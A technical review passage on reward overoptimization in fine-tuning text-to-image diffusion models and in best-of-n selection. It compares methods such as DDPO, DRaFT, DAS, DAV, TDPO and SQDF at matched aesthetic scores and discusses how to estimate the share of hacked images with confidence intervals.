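Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using 1.5 million user prompts. For 400 test prompts, they paired images that two models generated from the same seed. Five raters per pair chose the image with better quality, the one that matched the prompt better and the one they preferred overall. Raters preferred images from the team's own reinforcement learning method to those from the base model 80.3% of the time.

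| Method | ImageReward (optimized) | Aesthetic score (held out) | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training on base-model images | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT, repeated training on the model's own best images | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward, but people ranked it fourth. The held-out aesthetic score did not reveal this mismatch, since it was higher for both ReFL and RAFT than for the method that people ranked second.

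DRaFT and reinforcement learning reached nearly the same ImageReward score, but people preferred the images from reinforcement learning. DRaFT uses the reward's gradient directly, which the team suspects makes overoptimization more likely. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because every method except DRaFT also trained on ordinary images, which the team found reduces artifacts.

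The instructions to raters also affect the results. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues based theirs on the documents used to collect ImageReward's training data, so the test isn't fully independent of the reward. They also told raters that quality usually counts for more than matching the prompt, which can make the test underestimate drift from the prompt.

Public votes are a useful check on automatic judges. On Arena, a site where people choose between images from two unnamed models, Ban and colleagues' final model scored 69 points above its base model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The win rate was 66% with Gemini as the judge and 57% with GPT-5.4, though on different prompts.

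*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) is a good model for blinded labeling, although its labels record whether an image is correct, not whether it is overoptimized. Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses gave 6,371 labels, mostly for images shown in random order with the model hidden. In the main comparison, the same person labeled both models' images for each prompt, so a strict labeler affected both models equally. Two of the labelers agreed on 98 of 100 images that both judged. For best-of-n, the labelers judged the selected images as well as random ones, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary images can be wrong more often on images selected for a high score.

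### From average scores to the share of hacked images

Most papers report average scores but not the share of images that are hacked, which can't be inferred from the average. If a held-out score falls by 0.05 on average, every image may have lost an unnoticeable 0.05, or one image in ten may have lost 0.5. Averaging across defects causes a similar problem. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rate harsh sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns from 0 to 5, then reports the mean. An image with an extreme grid pattern and no other flaw gets 1.67, the same as one with ratings of 2, 2 and 1.

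None of these studies gives a human-labeled rate of overoptimized images for an ordinary set of prompts, but some come close. In the user study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, people picked the best-looking image from four models. The base model won 33.1% of the time, while Flow-GRPO won 17.9% at a text-accuracy reward of 0.87 and 8.1% at 0.95. Across these three models, an automatic style score fell only from 3.26 to 3.18 to 3.05. The winning shares show that people noticed the damage, but they depend on which models were compared. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) had 11 annotators per prompt judge whether fine-tuning had improved or worsened artifacts, but used prompts for which the base model already produced obvious artifacts.

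A research team can measure the rate itself at modest cost. Suppose it writes down what counts as hacked, then has labelers judge one base-model image and one fine-tuned image for each of 200 prompts. They mark 18 of the fine-tuned images as hacked, so the estimated rate is $\hat p = 0.09$. The Wilson interval, which works better than the textbook formula when rates are low, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

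With $n = 200$ labeled images and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs from 5.8% to 13.8%.

The labelers also mark four base-model images, or 2%. Some of these may be ordinary flaws and others labeling errors, so the increase is more informative than the rate itself. If only the fine-tuned image was hacked for 15 prompts, and only the base-model image for one, the increase is (15 − 1)/200, or 7 percentage points. Its standard error is

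$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{15 + 1 - \frac{(15-1)^2}{200}} \approx 0.019,$$

which gives an interval from about 3 to 11 points.

Labeling several images per prompt gives less information than labeling the same number of images from different prompts, because images for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With four images for each of 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 within prompts, 200 labels give about as much information as 105 independent ones. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the data, accounts for this correlation if it resamples prompts with all their images.

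If none of 200 images are hacked, the true rate of hacked images could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 images with no hacked ones among them.

An automatic detector can label that many, but the estimated rate of hacking must then be corrected for the detector's errors. Suppose it flags 80% of hacked images and 10% of clean ones. If it flags a share $f$ of a model's images, the corrected rate is $(f - 0.1)/(0.8 - 0.1)$, so 13.5% flagged means that about 5% are hacked. At that rate, only 30% of the flagged images are hacked. In the benchmarks used by *ArtifactLens* (2026), between 50% and 70% of images have artifacts. At a prevalence of 60%, about 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so its precision on such a benchmark would greatly overstate its precision on ordinary output.

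## Results at matched aesthetic scores

Held-out rewards and diversity tend to fall as the optimized score rises, so a method can look safe simply because it optimized less. It is fairer to compare methods at settings where they reach the same optimized score. Most such experiments optimize the LAION aesthetic score, use ImageReward as the held-out reward, and measure diversity by LPIPS distance.

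### How to match methods

To match methods, a researcher runs each one on the same prompts at several settings (training length, guidance strength, α or n), records the optimized score and the other measures, and compares the methods at an optimized score they all reach. The researcher should use only the optimized score to choose each method's setting, because picking the saved model, or checkpoint, with the best held-out reward would favor the method with the most checkpoints.

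Two methods rarely land on exactly the same score, so some interpolation is usually necessary. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, give results for DDPO at five points in training:

| DDPO epoch | Aesthetic score (optimized) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
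| 200 | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 6.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 |

Interpolating 57% of the way from epoch 300 to epoch 400 allows a comparison between DDPO and a method with an aesthetic score of 6.78. At that point, DDPO has a diversity of about 0.51 and an ImageReward of about 0.45.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the aesthetic score chosen for the match. Over the first 100 epochs, the aesthetic score rose by 0.68 with almost no loss of ImageReward. Between epochs 300 and 400, it rose by only 0.14 while ImageReward fell by 0.39. *Reward Score Matching* plots the whole curve of reward against diversity, which avoids having to choose one point. In one of its experiments, images could not be compared directly because nobody had kept the original baseline's checkpoints. Saving every checkpoint keeps that comparison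 possible.

Methods matched on score can still differ in KL divergence, because the gain in reward sets only a lower limit on it.

### DRaFT and DAS at a score of 7.22

Lee and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 40 animal prompts, using three random seeds and 32 images per prompt. They tested their own method, DAV, with and without a KL penalty, and TDPO, a variant of DDPO designed to reduce overoptimization. The last column gives training time on RTX 4090 graphics cards.

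| Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward (held out) | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | None |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 | Not reported |
| DRaFT with KL penalty | 6.78 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 220 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 72 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 83 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 99 |
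| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 | None |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 82 |

At the same aesthetic score, DAS, the particle method with reward gradients, kept all of the base model's diversity and slightly raised ImageReward, while DRaFT lost a large part of both. The diversity measure covers all images regardless of prompt, so it falls when different animals get the same background, as they appeared to in the DRaFT and DDPO images.

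The gap in diversity is well supported. With three runs per method, the difference is 0.19, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.28. The gap in ImageReward is less certain because DRaFT's runs varied so much (the standard deviation was 0.64). That difference is 0.88, with a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 2.5.

Lee and colleagues used the last DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints before the images collapsed, rather than checkpoints at a score chosen in advance. This choice shows each baseline at its highest usable score but close to its worst image quality. DDPO would have looked considerably better at epoch 300, with an aesthetic score 0.13 lower.

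Near an aesthetic score of 6.8, the methods rank differently on diversity and ImageReward. At 6.78, DRaFT with a KL penalty has the highest diversity (0.59, against about 0.51 for DDPO and 0.39 for TDPO) but the lowest ImageReward. The penalty weight was 0.035, so if training improved the penalized objective, the 1.38-point gain in aesthetic score limits the path KL to about 39 nats. Evidently, the images could still get worse within that limit.

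DAV had a higher aesthetic score, diversity and ImageReward than DRaFT, so it was better even without matching their aesthetic scores. With a KL penalty and two search candidates instead of four, DAV reached an aesthetic score of 7.11, close to that of DAS, with an ImageReward of 1.11 and a diversity of 0.58. A trained model can therefore keep its held-out reward at this aesthetic score, although DAV lost some diversity that DAS kept.

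### How DAV distills search into weights

DAV alternates between searching for good images and training on what the search found. During the search, the current model denoises each image with a small push along the reward gradient. At every step it draws four candidates and keeps one at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{p_k(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}\; e^{\gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r(x_{t-1})/\alpha},$$

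where $p_k$ is the current model's step, $m$ the guided step and $\hat r$ the predicted reward. The weights resemble those in DAS, but all four candidates start from the same noisy image. The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, with γ = 0.9, reduces the influence of the reward when the image is noisy. At the first of 50 steps it is about 0.006.

Training then raises the probability of the denoising steps that the search chose, by minimizing

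$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t).$$

This is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence of the search's trajectory distribution from the model's. The order is the reverse of the mode-seeking divergence, so the objective heavily penalizes the model for leaving out any trajectories the search found. The reward's gradient affects which trajectories the search produces but is never used directly to update the weights.

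Each search starts from the model updated in the previous round, so the reward's effect accumulates. If every search and update were exact, k rounds would reweight the base model's images by roughly $e^{k r(x)/\alpha}$. DAV's α of 0.005 therefore applies to a single round, and the total shift also depends on the number of rounds. The version with a KL penalty counteracts this accumulation by pulling the model back toward the base model.

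Repeating the search from the updated model appears essential. The aesthetic score did not rise when Lee and colleagues always searched from the base model, or when they reweighted ordinary samples instead of searching. Running the search once more on the finished DAV model raised the score from 8.04 to 9.18, with the same diversity and an ImageReward of 0.91.

### DAS against training and guidance

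Kim and colleagues, who developed DAS, had earlier compared it with DDPO, AlignProp and TDPO on animal prompts that were not used in training. DDPO and AlignProp reached high aesthetic scores but had low diversity and low held-out rewards. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp hardly helped. Even with the penalty, its images were usually unrecognizable by the end of training, so the team used earlier checkpoints. DAS matched or exceeded the trained models' aesthetic scores, while its diversity and held-out rewards stayed near those of the guidance methods, which had barely raised the aesthetic score.

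These methods stopped at different scores, so the comparison is only roughly matched. The later result from Lee and colleagues is better evidence for DAS, because they have a competing method and used half as many denoising steps.

Kim and colleagues also optimized weighted sums of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. For the trained methods, they mixed the parameters of two models, one trained on each reward. DAS gave a better trade-off between the two scores. With the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS included the dog whenever the aesthetic score had a weight below 0.9, while some of the mixed models' images had no dog.

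### TDPO at a score of 7

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed TDPO on the theory that models overfit because they receive one reward for a whole denoising run. TDPO trains a small extra network, called a critic, to estimate a reward for each denoising step. It also updates the generator after every step, so it makes 100 updates per epoch, compared with 2 in ordinary DDPO. A variant, TDPO-R, resets the critic's active neurons every 10 epochs.

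The team trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 45 animal names with AlignProp, DDPO and TDPO, then compared images from models whose outputs had aesthetic scores of 7 ± 0.1, using the same seed. AlignProp painted every animal in one fixed style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds. The comparison does match the models on the target score, but it uses only selected images from a single seed.

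The team's plots of held-out rewards over whole training runs let a reader match the methods at any score. TDPO and TDPO-R had higher held-out rewards than DDPO and AlignProp at the same training reward in three experiments:

- training on the aesthetic score and checking with ImageReward
- training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore
- training on PickScore and checking with HPSv2

The first experiment is the most informative, because HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same kind of CLIP network and may share errors. The advantage also held for eight new animals and for four longer prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit".

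Frequent updates do not explain the result, because DDPO with 100 updates per epoch learned faster but overoptimized more. Resetting the critic's active neurons reduced overoptimization more than a KL penalty did, while resetting its inactive neurons made overoptimization worse.

Other teams had less success with TDPO. Kim and colleagues found that it did not prevent overoptimization of the aesthetic score. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, it had the lowest diversity of any method, although its ImageReward was higher than DDPO's at nearly the same aesthetic score.

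### SQDF

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes SQDF, another way to train on reward gradients. SQDF takes a noisy image from a store of earlier runs and denoises it by one step. A consistency model, a network trained to go directly from a noisy image to a clean one, then predicts the final image. The reward's gradient passes back through this prediction and the single denoising step, so SQDF doesn't need to differentiate through the whole sampler. A KL penalty at each step keeps the fine-tuned model close to the base model.

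On Stable Diffusion v1.5, SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87. Its ImageReward was 1.14, up from 0.93 for the base model, and its LPIPS diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.56. DRaFT and ReFL also reached high aesthetic scores, but their ImageReward and diversity fell sharply. The visual comparison uses checkpoints at an aesthetic score of 8.0, or at the highest score for methods that never reached 8.0.

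To test whether a KL penalty alone would do as well as SQDF, Kang and colleagues added one to DRaFT and DDPO and varied its weight, α. SQDF mostly had the best trade-off, although each curve had only three points. All three methods nominally add the same penalty, but the useful weights were 2 to 4 for SQDF, 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO and 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT, so matching the methods by α instead of by reward would have been badly misleading.

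In one of the team's own tests, removing the store of earlier runs lowered diversity from 0.56 to 0.55 and raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06. Kang and colleagues take the drop in diversity as a sign that the store preserves variety, but because the aesthetic scores weren't matched, the extra optimization could account for the whole drop.

All five SQDF authors also worked on DAV, so the two papers are not independent evidence that careful training can avoid the damage.

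### With a limited number of reward queries

Sometimes scores are hard to obtain, for example when each one comes from a person. SEIKO is a method for this situation. It trains a substitute reward on the scores collected so far, fine-tunes the generator on the substitute by reward backpropagation with a KL penalty, and then collects more scores. It adds a bonus for images whose score is uncertain. The UCB version calculates this bonus from a linear model, and the Bootstrap version uses the disagreement among several networks.

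Kim and colleagues kept this procedure but replaced the fine-tuning with DAS, using four particles and 1,024 queries to the aesthetic score. Kang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with SQDF and allowed 15,360 queries.

| Queries | Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
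| 1,024 | DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 1,024 | DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| 15,360 | SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| 15,360 | SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| 15,360 | SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 15,360 | SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

With 1,024 queries, the two UCB versions had nearly the same aesthetic score, but their ImageReward differed by 1.56. SEIKO's aesthetic score was 0.11 higher. That would explain only about 0.3 of the gap if ImageReward fell as much per point of aesthetic score as it did for DDPO between epochs 300 and 400.

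With 15,360 queries, SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap have the closest aesthetic scores, but their ImageReward differs by 2.83. Both methods change the generator's weights, so the difference must come from how they train. One likely reason is that SEIKO's gradient passes through many denoising steps and can exploit errors in the substitute reward. However, the settings also differed, with SQDF making 20 rounds of updates between queries and SEIKO making 5.

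### Newer base models

Some of the damage may be specific to Stable Diffusion v1.5, which dates from 2022. Kang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the larger SDXL. DRaFT reached an aesthetic score of 7.18, close to its 7.22 on v1.5 in the DAV experiment, but ImageReward rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Diversity still fell, from 0.59 to 0.49. SQDF did better on all three measures, with an aesthetic score of 7.86, an ImageReward of 1.21 and a diversity of 0.51.

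DAS did poorly in one comparison on a newer model, FLUX.1-dev. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) uses ImageReward as the target and compares methods by satisfaction rate, based on a reward threshold of 1.23.

| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Satisfaction rate | LPIPS diversity | HPSv3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.64 | 9.65 |
| DAS | 0.58 | 0.03 | 9.75 |
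| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.61 | 0.20 | 9.74 |
| SatisDive (the paper's own method) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 9.72 |

An LPIPS diversity of 0.03 means that the images for a prompt were almost identical. This did not show in the held-out rewards, since all three methods had nearly the same HPSv3 score. The result seems to contradict the high diversity of DAS in the earlier experiments. Possibly the images came from one run, where particles often descend from the same ancestor, and separate runs would have given more variety. This is worth testing for when DAS is used to offer several versions of a picture.

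Other recent experiments are encouraging but do not compare results at matched aesthetic scores. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), a model trained to improve the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo for the aesthetic score kept 99.2% of its LPIPS diversity after 800 training steps. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) tested its method on FLUX with 1,000 prompts and PickScore as the target. The method reached a PickScore of 0.266, compared with 0.244 for the baselines. It also scored higher on the held-out HPSv2 (0.315 compared with 0.303), but its aesthetic score was slightly lower (5.62 compared with about 5.70).

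### Prompts, computing time and the missing baseline

In most of these experiments the prompt is just an animal's name, such as "cat", so ImageReward falls mainly when the animal becomes hard to recognize. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether training on the aesthetic score makes a model ignore colors, numbers or positions. Kang and colleagues also evaluated the aesthetic-score models on the prompts used to train them, which would not show whether the models got worse at drawing other subjects. The teams that developed DAV, DAS, TDPO and SQDF all relied on automatic scores and example pictures, without a blinded test by people.

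Computing time was not matched either. DRaFT took 1.7 GPU-hours to reach a score of 7.22, while DAV took 82 to reach 8.04. DAS needs no training but takes longer to generate each image. Singhal and colleagues measured 55 seconds per prompt for steering with gradients and four particles. At that speed, DAV's training would take as long as about 5,400 DAS runs, although the hardware may have differed. DAS would take less total computing time than a trained model for a few hundred pictures, but more for a public image service.

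When methods get the same computing time, which one does better can depend on the base model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compared several sampling methods on an equal budget, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Guidance from a trained critic beat best-of-n on a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 but lost to it on a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

None of the comparisons on the aesthetic score includes best-of-n. To reach 7.22, best-of-n would probably need thousands of images or more for each one it keeps, but a comparison at a lower score would be practical. DDPO had reached 6.08 after 100 epochs, a gain of 0.68 points. If scores are Gaussian with a per-prompt standard deviation between 0.35 and 0.5, best-of-n would need only about 7 to 24 images per image kept for the same gain. DDPO had done almost no measurable damage by then, so the comparison would show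 whether best-of-n is equally harmless at that score.

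## Results for best-of-n selection

One experiment partly fills the gap left by the lack of a direct comparison between best-of-n and DDPO. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 96 candidates with FLUX.1-dev for each of 200 prompts and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. The mean aesthetic score rose by 0.59 points, nearly as much as in DDPO's first 100 epochs. The held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 0.99. Selection was therefore about as harmless as DDPO had been at that stage, although the base models and prompts differed. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 3.57 nats for choosing among 96 images.

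The gain was small for 96 images. If scores are Gaussian, the best of 96 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies a standard deviation of only 0.24 per prompt. The earlier calculations assumed 0.35 to 0.5. At 0.24, the 1.82-point gain that DRaFT reached on Stable Diffusion v1.5 would be more than seven standard deviations, which best-of-n could not reach with any practical n.

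### Verifier hacking

Ma and colleagues repeated the selection with other rewards. In the table, "combined rank" means choosing the image with the best average rank on the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward. The last column is a grade out of 100 from the language model Gemini, which was not used to select images.

| Choice among 96 images | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
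|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Combined rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other, but Gemini preferred the selected images in every case. The damage was clearer on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images match the details in a prompt. Choosing among 64 images by aesthetic score lowered the score for correct textures from 0.629 to 0.583 and the score for complex prompts from 0.360 to 0.347. Choosing by ImageReward raised them to 0.736 and 0.381. Selection can therefore overoptimize at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats when the reward doesn't measure something the user asked for.

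The team calls this verifier hacking, where the verifier is the model that scores the candidates. They first saw it with a generator trained on ImageNet categories. When they selected images by a classifier's confidence, the images became easier to recognize but much less varied. The classifier scores each image separately, so its scores don't reward variety. The team also attributes the problem to best-of-n itself, because it searches the whole space of starting noises and quickly finds images that match the classifier's biases.

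They therefore tried two local searches. Zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths adds noise to partly denoised images, denoises them again and keeps the most promising. Both reduced the loss of variety on ImageNet.

On FLUX, the local searches had no clear advantage over best-of-n for the same computing time. With the aesthetic score as the target, zero-order search reached 6.33, compared with 6.38 for best-of-n. Its CLIPScore was the same and its ImageReward was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 0.99), so it seems to have optimized a little less rather than more safely. Best-of-n makes no image more than n times as likely, but this guarantee does not apply to the local searches because each round's candidates depend on earlier choices.

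### A poor reward gets worse as n grows

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated images with Stable Diffusion v2.1 for 90 prompts and chose the best of 16, 64 and 256 with five rewards: CLIP, BLIP-2 (a vision-language network not trained on human preferences), ImageReward, PickScore and their own reward, TextNorm.

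Images selected with BLIP-2 got worse as n grew. The other rewards generally did better, but some images selected with ImageReward showed objects that were only partly visible, and some selected with CLIP looked less realistic at higher n. These findings come from example images, not from failure rates measured at each n.

The team's benchmark helps explain the difference. Three people judged whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. The table gives the probability that a reward scores a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

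| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

A reward can average above 0.5 and still be systematically wrong on some prompts. On the prompt for two cats, BLIP-2 scored 0.12, so it usually ranked the wrong images higher, while PickScore scored 1.00. Drawing more images for such a prompt gives BLIP-2 more wrong images to select.

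TextNorm checks whether a reward can tell the prompt from similar ones. For "two dogs", the similar prompts might include "three dogs" and "two cats". If $r(c, x)$ is the reward of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the similar prompts, the new score is

$$\frac{e^{r(c,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c,x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}},$$

where τ controls how sharply the score responds to differences. An image that scores equally well for "three dogs" loses much of its credit for "two dogs". The full method applies this to both ImageReward and PickScore and averages the results, in some cases subtracting a penalty when the two disagree.

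TextNorm's performance depends heavily on the choice of similar prompts. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 across the benchmark. Normalizing it with random prompts lowered the average to 0.641, while using prompts written by a language model raised it to 0.780. Adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822, so combining two rewards accounts for much of TextNorm's advantage. The team also tuned TextNorm lightly on this benchmark, which probably inflates its score slightly.

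People then compared images chosen by TextNorm with images chosen by the other rewards at the same n. For agreement with the prompt, TextNorm's images won two to three times as often as they lost against those chosen by ImageReward and PickScore. Their image quality was similar or slightly worse. These comparisons don't show whether a larger n makes the images worse.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator on ImageReward, PickScore and TextNorm, using 30 of the prompts. They used two methods: selection, which trained on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt, and DDPO. With selection, people again preferred TextNorm for agreement with the prompt, without a loss of quality. With DDPO, TextNorm's advantage on agreement was larger, but its images lost more quality. The team suspects that the reward reflects its labelers' focus on agreement and that reinforcement learning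 exploited this more strongly. Although the same reward did more harm with DDPO than with selection, the experiment did not compare the two methods at equal reward.

### How many base images equal one trained image

Bhatnagar asked how large n must be for best-of-n to match the accuracy of one image from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was its public Flow-GRPO version. The training reward was GenEval's automatic check that an image has the correct objects, counts, colors and positions. It doesn't measure whether the image is attractive.

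The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording but use new combinations or new objects. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges. One was a vision-language model that answered separate questions about the image, and the other was an object detector combined with a color classifier. Several pickers chose among the base model's images. The main picker was a different vision-language model, which answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the image matched the prompt.

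| Image | Correct according to both judges |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16, PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best-of-16, CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Best-of-16, vision-language picker | 58.8% |
| Best-of-16, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One image from the trained model | 68.0% |

The perfect picker uses the judges' verdicts to return a correct image whenever there is one. It matched the trained model at n = 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), a value interpolated between whole numbers.

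No one has such a picker in practice. Bhatnagar chose the main test before generating any test images. It compared best-of-16, using the vision-language picker, with a single image from the trained model. Best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind, with an interval of 5.7 to 12.8 points. When people judged the images, it was 5.5 points behind in one check and 6.5 in another. Doubling n to 32 raised the judges' figure only to 60.3%.

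PickScore was much less useful. Choosing among 16 images with it improved accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 34.4 for a perfect picker. Even at n = 32, it did not match the trained model. Adding PickScore to the vision-language picker made that picker worse. A reward trained on general preferences can therefore be a poor predictor of whether an image has the right number of objects in the right places.

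The vision-language picker showed little overoptimization. Over the whole prompt set, its accuracy was still rising at n = 32. On the 156 hardest prompts, it rose until about n = 120 and then leveled off. The exception was prompts with objects outside the GenEval detector's classes, where accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32.

Selecting for correctness did not lower aesthetic scores either. Base, selected and trained images all scored about 5.4. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) reports a similar result for selection by a vision-language model. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward stayed level or rose slightly, while diversity fell by 1 to 5%. For the same number of generated images, stopping at the first acceptable one was more accurate than drawing a fixed number and choosing the best. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a threshold makes better use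 of computing time.

The trained model's advantage also depends on how it was trained. A Flow-GRPO version without the KL penalty was correct on only 58.1% of Bhatnagar's prompts, which best-of-16 matched. The penalty may have helped the training carry over to new prompts, but the runs could also differ in other ways, such as how long they lasted.

Best-of-16 selection took 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from the trained model. If training takes 2,000 GPU-hours, the time saved on generation equals the training time after about 267,000 prompts.

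### Positions and the limits of selection

The average gap doesn't show how widely the gap varies between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts specify a position, such as one object being left of another. The table gives the accuracy of the selected image from the base model minus that of one image from the trained model, in percentage points. People judged the accuracy.

| Picker | n | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
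|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

When people judged the results, the picker that always chose correctly by the judges' standards did not match the trained model by n = 32, mainly because the judges had rejected about one in six of the trained model's correct images. When people looked through the base model's images themselves, they found at least one correct image among eight as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. That test may slightly favor the base model, because the same person saw a prompt's base images one after another.

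For prompts that didn't specify a position, about three images from the base model were enough when a person chose among them. For prompts that did, people found a correct image among eight in only 51.9% of cases, while a single image from the trained model was correct in 92.4%. A better selection method can't close this gap if none of the candidates is correct.

On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar also switched models partway through denoising. Using the trained model for only the first 8 of 40 steps kept 89% of the improvement. These steps set the coarse layout, so this result fits the large gains on positions.

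Training did not help with every kind of prompt. For prompts that asked for two different counts, such as three books and four bottles, people judged best-of-16 correct 36.7% of the time and the trained model correct 18.3% of the time. The training prompts had asked for only one count at a time.

With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20. Eight of the remaining ten combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. If no correct image appears in 1,024 tries, the base model's chance of producing one on each try is probably below 0.3%, so best-of-16 would find a correct image less than 5% of the time. The chance could be somewhat higher, because people checked only the images the automatic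 judges passed and a few other promising ones.

### Two judges with opposite errors

On the images from the first human check, best-of-16 scored 10.8 points below the trained model under the detector judge and 0.5 points above it under the vision-language judge. People rated it 5.5 points below.

| | Best-of-16 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct images passed by the detector judge | 78.9% | 89.7% |
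| Wrong images passed by the detector judge | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Correct images passed by the vision-language judge | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images passed by the vision-language judge | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The detector judge missed more of the correct images from best-of-16. Most of this difference came from prompts that mention colors, where the judge used the same color classifier as the training reward. The trained model had learned to satisfy that classifier. The bias remained when Bhatnagar substituted a different classifier, so the shared classifier does not fully explain it.

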